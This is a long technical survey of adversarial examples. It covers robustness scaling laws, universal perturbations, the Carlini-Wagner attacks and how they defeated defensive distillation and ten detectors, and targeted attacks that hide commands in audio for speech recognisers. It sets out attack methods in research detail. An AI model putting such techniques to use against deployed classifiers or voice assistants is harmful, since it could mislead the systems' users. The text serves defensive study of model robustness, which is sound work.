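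Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) later tested the law with a different attack and larger samples. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, they ran projected gradient descent inside random subspaces on an MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 10,000 images for the last. They plotted the attack's success rate against the permitted L2 length, with one curve for each subspace dimension m. When they multiplied the lengths by √(m/d), where d is the input dimension, the curves overlapped almost exactly. The law therefore describes the share of images an attacker can fool as well as the average distance to the decision boundary.

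The exponent depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Under an L∞ limit, Godfrey and colleagues had to multiply the limit by m/d to align the curves. So an attacker who controls a random 1% of the input values needs about 100 times the usual L∞ limit, but only ten times the usual L2 length. Both rules follow from a linear classifier, whose score shifts under an L∞ limit in proportion to the number of values the attacker controls.

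### Universal perturbations

The √d law concerns one image at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation could change a network's prediction on most images. They started with a zero perturbation and went through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the prediction for an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it, and scaled the total back to the permitted size.

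On six ImageNet networks, perturbations with an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps changed the answers on 78% to 94% of validation images, none of which were used to build them. With an L2 limit of 2,000, the range was 82% to 90%. For comparison, an average image has an L2 norm of about 50,000 on the same 0 to 255 scale. The perturbations also transferred between networks. One made for VGG-19 changed the answers of each of the other five on at least 53% of images.

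A random vector of length 2,000 changed the answer of CaffeNet, one of the six networks, on only 10% of images. By the √d law, random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change the answer on a typical image. The boundaries near different images must face in related directions. If they didn't, any fixed vector would act like random noise on most images, and a universal perturbation would also need a length of about 20,000, but one of about 2,000 was enough.

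Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this by collecting the minimal perturbations of many images, each of which points straight at the nearest boundary. They used a singular value decomposition to find the directions these perturbations had most in common, and a small number of directions accounted for much of the set. A random vector of length 2,000, drawn from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions, changed the network's answer on 38% of new images.

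The flat-boundary calculation gives nearly the same figure. A random-noise length of 20,000 implies a minimal perturbation of about 52. If the direction to the boundary lies entirely within the 100 shared dimensions, a random vector from that space has a typical component of 1/√100 towards the boundary, rather than 1/388, so a vector of length 2,000 crosses it in about 40% of draws. The agreement is partly luck, since minimal perturbations differ between images and do not lie entirely in the shared space. But it shows that a network resists random noise because the noise is spread over many directions, and that it loses most of this resistance when the noise is confined to directions it is sensitive to.

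### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Later, direct measurements of curvature explained why the boundary looked so straight in random planes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the boundary's curvature in every direction near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks. It was close to zero in the great majority of directions and substantial in a few, which different images shared. When projected onto the 200 most curved shared directions, LeNet's adversarial perturbations kept 64% of their length, while random noise kept only 25%, about the √(200/3072) expected by chance. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports the same pattern in the network's scores. Moving along flat directions barely changes them, while moving along highly curved ones can change the class.

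The worst-case limit on curvature in the 2016 theorem is stricter than necessary. A boundary may bend sharply in a few directions without much effect on the network's robustness to random noise, because little of the noise lies in those directions.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 ResNets with a method that corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. They built a subspace around each of 100 test images by finding the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and it was usually short in the directions between them too. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. The boundary again curved more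 in these subspaces than in random ones.

In ordinarily trained networks, the decision boundary near a test image tended to curve away from it. With a slight curve of this kind, perturbations restricted to a random subspace would have to be longer to reach the boundary than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. The average lengths in the 2016 experiments were slightly above the prediction, although an imperfect search within the subspaces could also have caused this.

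### What the law assumes and leaves open

The original law assumes a smooth boundary and noise that spreads evenly over all directions. The boundaries of ReLU networks are not exactly smooth, because they are made of flat pieces joined at creases. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the smoothness assumption with a weaker one that allows creases. They required only that, near the image, the boundary lie between two parallel planes close to the boundary point nearest the image.

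They also showed that the factor remains of order √d for Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations, provided that the classifier's weights do not line up with the directions in which the noise is strongest. If they do line up, the factor shrinks. In the extreme case, where a classifier uses only one input value and the noise is uniform within an L∞ limit, the factor √d disappears because noise and attack act on the same number.

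The law gives the ratio between two distances but does not explain why either is small or large. A network with a minimal perturbation of 5 would satisfy it as well as one with a minimal perturbation of 0.05. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers (2023)* makes a related point using simple models, where the contrast between the effects of noise and attacks can be proved. This contrast depends on a suitable margin between typical data and the boundary, and it disappears in a modified model.

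In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues addressed the size of the minimal perturbation, but only for simple classifiers. They imagined images that each contain one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the first class than in the second. A linear classifier cannot detect the direction of the line, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values. A faint change in overall brightness is then enough to make it misclassify an image. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction, and the smallest change that makes it misclassify an image visibly alters the line.

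They proved a general version for linear classifiers. If the two classes are equally common and the score has no constant term, a classifier that makes no errors has an average minimal perturbation of at most half the distance between the classes' average images. For the 4s and 5s this limit was 0.14, although the nearest digit of the other class was on average 0.72 away. They attributed the vulnerability to classifiers that were too inflexible for the task. They had no such limit for deep networks, but in an experiment on three CIFAR-10 networks with error rates of about 35%, a second layer increased the minimal perturbation considerably and a third hardly increased it further.

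## The Carlini and Wagner attacks on image classifiers, 2016 to 2017

In early 2016, defensive distillation looked like an especially promising defence against adversarial examples. This change to the training procedure had cut the success rate of a strong attack on MNIST from about 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. Distillation had stopped existing attacks from finding adversarial examples, but there were still adversarial examples close to the original images.

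### Defensive distillation and the attack it stopped

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. At each step, it computes how fast each class's output rises or falls as each pixel brightens. It then considers pairs of pixels that together raise the target class's output and lower the sum of the other classes' outputs, picks the pair with the largest product of these two effects, and sets both pixels to full brightness.

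The attack uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels both raise the target class and lower the other classes. Suppose one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other classes by 0.1, while another lowers the target by 0.5 and the other classes by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the other classes by 5.9. On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen wrong class in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

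Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small network on the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for robustness instead. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

$$\text{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

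A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at T = 100. The training has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
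4. Put the second network to use at temperature 1.

A soft label for a badly written 7 might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to discourage overconfident fitting and so produce a smoother function. At T = 100, the success rate of JSMA fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, when the attack could alter at most 112 values per image. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

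Distillation made the gradients that the attack relies on almost vanish. At T = 100, it raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of smoothness. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because the known attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any model. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

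### Choosing what to minimise

Szegedy and colleagues had searched for adversarial examples by minimising the distance plus a cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner kept that general form and tested each of its parts. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The objective f must be zero or negative exactly when the network classifies the input as t, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on MNIST, with randomly chosen targets. The lengths in the table are for successful attacks only.

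| Objective | Built from | Success | Mean L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂ | Gap between the highest other probability and the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| f₃ | Smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 |
| f₄ | Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅ | Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| f₆ | Gap between the highest other logit and the target's | 100% | 3.47 |
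| f₇ | Smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 |

The table describes f₁ and f₅ loosely because the printed formula for f₁ has the wrong sign and the one for f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The lengths are about twice those in the paper's main results, and the paper does not explain why, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. Of the functions compared, f₆ did best. The average for f₂ is low because it covers only the easier 44% of cases.

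The differences stem from the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had described. Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. For one objective, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

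No single value of c works well at both ends of such a curve. With f₄, c had to average about a million for the search to change the image at all. Once the image had changed a little, that weight made the distance term negligible, and the search moved quickly towards the target class by a needlessly long route. The gradient of a logit changes much less during the search, so one moderate c works throughout.

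The attack uses f₆ with one addition, a confidence setting κ:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z(x′) stands for the logits. If the logits are (5, 2, 1) and class 2 is the target, the highest rival logit is 5, so f = 5 − 2 = 3. The attack might change the logits to (3.4, 3.6, 1). With κ = 0, f is then zero, and the search only has to shorten the perturbation. With κ = 2, f keeps falling until the target leads by 2, which makes it e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the runner-up. The third class affects f only if its logit becomes the highest rival.

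### Running the search

Gradient descent can push a pixel below black or above white. Box-constrained L-BFGS prevents this, but most optimisers used with neural networks do not. Resetting stray pixels after each step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective creates flat regions from which the search may not return. Carlini and Wagner instead replaced each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

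$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. The method of keeping pixel values in this range mattered less than the choice of objective. With f₆ and random targets, the mean perturbation length was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipping and 3.41 with resetting, so resetting did slightly better than tanh in this test.

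The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each variable. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum gave equally good results but took longer. The attack uses a binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target class. On MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. In the comparison of objectives, each attempt used 20 values of c and 10,000 Adam steps for each value, or 200,000 steps in total.

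To reduce the risk of settling in a poor local minimum, the attack can start from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. It must also round each value in the image to a whole brightness level. The average perturbation it found on ImageNet, if spread evenly, would change each value by less than half a level, so rounding could erase much of it. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, a further search adjusts one value at a time until it is, and this search never failed.

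### The L0 and L∞ attacks

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise L0, the number of changed pixels, because L0 has no useful gradient. It stays the same when the value of an already changed pixel shifts a little further, and it jumps when the value of an untouched pixel shifts at all.

Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels, starting with all of them. After each success, they multiply the change in each pixel by the gradient of f there, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to the result. They restore the pixel with the smallest product to its original value, keep it fixed in later runs, and start the next run from the current solution. When the L2 attack fails, the last successful set is the answer. Choosing which pixel to restore by the smallest change alone left 1.5 times as many altered pixels. JSMA instead starts with no altered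 pixels and adds them greedily.

The L∞ distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient depends only on the largest change. Suppose one value has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance penalises only the first, so the next step may reduce it to 0.49 and let the second grow to 0.50. The search can alternate between the two indefinitely without making progress.

The L∞ attack replaces the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

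$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold τ starts at 1, which permits any change. Whenever the search brings all the changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again. Because the attack penalizes every change above τ, reducing one no longer lets another grow. The attack needs about 40 reductions to reach its average result on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.013.

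### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the first two, they trained the network designs that Papernot and colleagues had used. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception v3, a widely used trained network. The table gives average perturbation sizes for randomly chosen targets. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time unless the table states another rate.

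| Distance and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2: Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L0: Carlini and Wagner | 16 pixels | 13 pixels | 410 pixels |
| L0: JSMA, two versions | 45 and 56 | 58 and 110 | too slow to run |
| L∞: Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞: repeated gradient-sign steps | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞: one gradient-sign step | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

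An L2 length of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 is a change of about one and a half brightness levels per value. The 410 pixels on ImageNet are less than 0.5% of the image. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it would have had to compare tens of billions of pairs at each step.

DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so it should be compared with the new attack on the easiest target class for each image. The new attack's perturbations had average lengths of 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, against 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that the 2016 boundary measurements, which relied on DeepFool, overestimated the absolute distances, even if the ratios between them were sound.

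The improvement was smallest for L∞. Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks found closer examples for every distance and dataset, but in their own results repeated gradient-sign steps did better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, needing a change of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the new attack. They also wrote that changing the lowest bit of each ImageNet value was enough to produce any desired label. That is a change of one brightness level, or about 0.004, which matches their average when any wrong label counted as success. But random targets took 0.006 on average, and the least likely class took 0.01.

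A stronger attack can also change what researchers infer about a network. When Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to make a network classify a blank image as each digit, people could clearly recognise a 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the altered images, which suggested that the network had learned the shapes of digits. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their attacks, which made smaller changes, and no digit was recognisable.

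### Why distillation had seemed to work

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke distillation for the first time with a slightly modified JSMA, described in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST networks distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. They had tuned the changes for distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation made networks weaker, but it gives little sign that distillation protected them.

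The cause was the change in temperature between training and use. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. In use, the logits are no longer divided, so the softmax receives them at their full size. On MNIST, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

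Multiplying the earlier logits of 5, 2 and 1 by 100 lowers the probability of class 2 from 0.05 to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as exactly zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. L-BFGS and DeepFool then have no direction to follow. However, the multiplication doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network's answers and decision boundary stay the same. The tiny gradients that Papernot and colleagues had measured came mostly from large logits.

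JSMA can also work directly on the logits, which avoids the rounding, but this version failed on distilled networks for another reason. It treats all changes in logits as equally important, a mistake that larger logits magnify. For example, if changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and another class's by 15, the attack rejects that pixel, even when the other class's probability stays near zero.

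Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by T. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simple gradient-sign attacks succeed against distillation when they target a specific wrong class. This is partly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus its label. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, this difference is close to zero for the correct label. For a wrong target label it is close to −1, provided that the software computes the loss from the logits and not from probabilities already rounded to zero.

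The full attacks, which use logits throughout, succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. With random targets, the average L2 length was 2.2 on MNIST, up from 1.76, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.33. Carlini and Wagner called the benefit marginal. This slightly understates the benefit on CIFAR-10, where the length rose by about 80%, but 0.60 still means a typical change of less than three brightness levels. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, while the average distance found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

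### High-confidence examples and transfer

The second break used examples made on another network, so it did not need the distilled network's gradients. Szegedy and colleagues had found that an example that only just crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. The setting κ lets an attacker push the example further past the first network's boundary, so that the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

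To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on different halves of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was a distilled one, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome this by using a higher confidence setting, which required a larger perturbation.

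Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both attacks had broken the defence. They attributed the success of the direct attack to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks use but does not reduce the model's errors. Their revised defence kept the temperature at 1 throughout and added an outlier class for inputs about which the first network was uncertain. On MNIST it recognised or rejected many adversarial examples, but Carlini and Wagner's method still succeeded at some confidence settings. Papernot and McDaniel described their evaluation as preliminary.

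In the two papers on distillation, Carlini and Wagner also advised anyone proposing a defence to test it directly with a powerful attack, starting with an L2 attack, and to show that high-confidence examples made on an undefended network do not transfer to the defended one. They added that when an attack fails, the evaluator should find out why, since a small change to the attack may be enough to make it succeed.

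### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

By 2017 several groups had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who ran the L2 attack on the classifier without knowing about the detector, then one who knew everything about it. Where useful, they added an attacker who knew the detection method but had to train a substitute detector. The L2 lengths below are averages for successful attacks, and a false alarm is an unaltered image that the detector rejects.

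| Method | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST length rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network examining the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | MNIST length rose from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Second network reading hidden layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 length rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
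| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Attack avoided the components it checked |
| Classifier limited to the main components | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Already ineffective |
| Statistical test on a batch of images | Missed a batch of 100 adversarial images | Already ineffective |
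| Likelihood of the last hidden layer's output | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST length rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement when units are dropped at random | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST length rose to 3.68, CIFAR-10 length to 1.1 |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase in length |

Weak attacks had made several of these methods look more effective than they were. The detector that uses hidden-layer outputs caught 99% of examples from JSMA and the fast gradient sign method, but with the L2 attack it missed a fifth of adversarial examples and rejected more than a quarter of ordinary images.

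To defeat a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function with an extra class:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

The first N outputs of G are the classifier's own logits Z_F. When the detector flags an image, its score Z_D is positive, which makes G's extra output larger than all the others. An image that G assigns to the target class therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector, and the L2 attack can search for such an image in the usual way. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it changes almost linearly, so one value of c can be used for the whole search.

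The same recipe failed at first against a detector based on dropout, which runs an image through the network many times with different units randomly switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary. The merged function used probabilities instead of logits, no value of c worked well, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner then replaced the merged function with the sum of the logit objective over many copies of the network, each with random units switched off, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

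Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defenses that they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it made the necessary perturbation about five times as long, because the perturbation had to fool many versions of the network at once, much as a transferable example does. But the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

MNIST was also a misleading test set. Adversarial digits differed clearly from real ones in the least important principal components, which are the patterns along which the images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images, where real digits are almost always black and the attack had left faint marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference vanished there. The likelihood detector was among the strongest on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it assigned the adversarial image a higher likelihood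 than the original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing on more than MNIST, reporting false alarms along with detections, and publishing the code, since seven of the ten methods had been released without it.

### Limits of the attack

The L2 and L∞ attacks were more precise than earlier attacks for the same distances but usually ran 10 to 100 times slower, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker altering one image but too slow for a defender who wants to train on fresh adversarial examples at every step. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used set of attack programs, suggests fixing c to save time. This skips the search for the best balance between distance and success.

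Attacks are also harder to compare when they use different amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 versions of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, giving every version the same maximum number of passes through the network. Very few outperformed the rest, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. The logit difference that Carlini and Wagner introduced remained one of the three objectives that most attacks used.

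The attack also needs the network's weights. Without them, an attacker has to make examples on a substitute network and rely on them transferring to the target, which takes larger changes to the image. In the 2017 tests on undefended MNIST networks, transferred examples fooled the target 98% of the time with changes of average L2 length 5.1, compared with 2.05 for direct attacks.

The attack does not always find the nearest adversarial example. When Carlini and colleagues compared its results with proven minimum perturbations on a tiny MNIST network, they found that the largest errors clustered on particular images. If the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for many others on the same image, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction. A small first step towards the true minimum corrected the search, but random first steps made little difference, so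 extra starting points are a weak safeguard against the largest errors. For larger networks the true minimum is usually unknown, so Cinà and colleagues measured each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of their 102 programs had found.

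## Attacks on speech recognition, 2016 to 2026

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a speech recogniser outputs a sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. The recogniser first applies a frequency transform, which summarises the pitches in each short stretch of the recording. Many recognisers then use a recurrent network, which reads those stretches in order and carries information from one to the next. A targeted attack has to compute gradients through these steps and get every character of the target sentence right. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that the best earlier targeted attack, Houdini, could produce only phrases that sounded like the original.

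Attackers already had other ways to give a machine commands that people would not notice. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes two. The "hidden voice commands" of 2016 were made by working backwards from the features a recogniser extracts, and most people heard them as noise. DolphinAttack, from 2017, carried commands on ultrasound above 20 kHz and relied on the microphone's quirks to bring them back into the range of speech, so the attacker had to tune it to one type of microphone. Both methods create new sounds, whereas an adversarial example slightly changes an existing recording.

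### From frames to sentences

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser, with full knowledge of its weights. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. The training data doesn't mark which frame contains which letter, so DeepSpeech learns with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which accounts for every possible way of matching letters to frames.

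An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn it into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so that "a a b _ _ b" becomes "abb". The probability of a phrase p is the sum over all alignments π that produce it:

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p}\ \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{CTC loss} = -\log \Pr(p \mid x)$$

Here f(x)ⁱ stands for the probabilities in frame i. Take a recording of two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank. Three alignments produce the text "a", with probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, for a total of 0.64. The most likely alignment is two blanks, at 0.36, and it produces no text. Greedy decoding uses only the most likely alignment, so it returns nothing, while beam search follows several alignments at once and returns "a".

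### The two-stage attack

Carlini and Wagner measured a perturbation by comparing its largest value with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

The decibel measure is a relative L∞ distance on a logarithmic scale. A perturbation at −20 dB has a peak amplitude 10% of the recording's, and one at −40 dB has a peak amplitude 1% of the recording's.

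The first stage of the attack looks for a small change that makes DeepSpeech output a target phrase t:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The limit τ starts high, and the attack lowers it each time the search succeeds, until it can find no solution. The search runs Adam for up to 5,000 steps, backpropagating the gradient to the individual waveform samples. Attacking one recording took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

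Minimising CTC loss makes the perturbation larger than necessary. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but lowering the loss also raises the score of the A, which is already correct. The second stage therefore keeps the alignment found by the first and applies the margin objective from the image attack to each frame, so that the search stops strengthening a character once it has the highest score in its frame. Each frame also gets its own weight, because some characters are harder to produce than others.

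They tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong transcriptions as targets for each clip. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the target text. The table gives the mean perturbation for this test and for three variations on it.

| Task | Mean change | As a share of peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence, first stage | −31 dB | 2.8% |
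| The same, second stage, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

The abstract describes the altered recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals. That matches the mean change of −31 dB only if similarity refers to power, which is proportional to the square of amplitude. 95% of the changes were between −45 and −15 dB, and a change at −15 dB reaches 18% of the original recording's peak amplitude.

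The improvement from −31 to −38 dB made the transcriptions less exact. With beam search, DeepSpeech often transcribed the second-stage recordings as text that was closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, since it writes at most one character per frame.

Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB to the change. Longer recordings were easier to alter, which Carlini and Wagner attributed partly to how easy it is to silence sounds. An attacker can silence the unwanted sounds in a long recording and leave a sequence close to the target, but has to create new sounds in a short one.

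### Single steps, noise and compression

The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a recording but could not make it output a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along the attack's direction and along the line to a known adversarial example. Along the attack's direction, the loss fell faster at first but levelled off well short of the target. They attributed this to the frequency transform and the many rounds of recurrent processing, and concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold for audio.

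The contrast with images is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A single gradient-sign step rarely produced a chosen class on ImageNet either, and a target sentence requires many correct choices. The plot shows that the gradient near the original recording is a poor guide to a distant target. It provides little evidence on whether near-linearity explains untargeted errors, which a single step could still cause.

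Adding a little random noise to a first-stage adversarial recording removed the target transcription, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcription of an ordinary recording. Like minimal adversarial images, these recordings lie just past a decision boundary, whereas ordinary speech usually lies further from one.

An attacker can make adversarial examples more resistant to noise by changing the recording more. Carlini and Wagner optimised over many random draws of noise to make examples that survived noise at −30 dB. The changes were about 10 dB louder than in ordinary adversarial examples, or roughly three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, they had to be about 15 dB louder than in ordinary examples, or between five and six times the amplitude. MP3 compression has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner computed gradients as if it left the recording unchanged.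 Individual steps were probably wrong, but on average they led in a useful direction. None of the examples in the paper worked when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone.

### Hiding the change from listeners

A limit on peak amplitude does not reflect what people hear. A loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so MP3 compression can discard the masked parts of a recording. Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to decide where an attack could add sound. They attacked Kaldi, a hybrid system in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds and a separate search finds the most likely words.

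Without the thresholds, the recognizer got only 1.43% of the words in the hidden command wrong, but the added noise was easy to hear. Limiting the noise to 20 dB above the thresholds raised the error rate to 64.29%. Matching the hidden command to the most suitable moments in the recording lowered the error rate to 36.43% and made the noise even quieter. With up to 5,000 steps and noise allowed up to 40 dB above the thresholds, the attack embedded the exact command in 98 of 100 speech recordings.

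In a listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings with almost the same word error rate, 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. This rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. No listener understood a hidden command. In a separate test that let people compare the sound quality of the versions directly, they usually rated the original higher.

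In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues extended masking-based attacks to Lingvo, an end-to-end neural speech recogniser. They first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, then removed the limit on its size and penalised only the parts that rose above the masking threshold. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target, although Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

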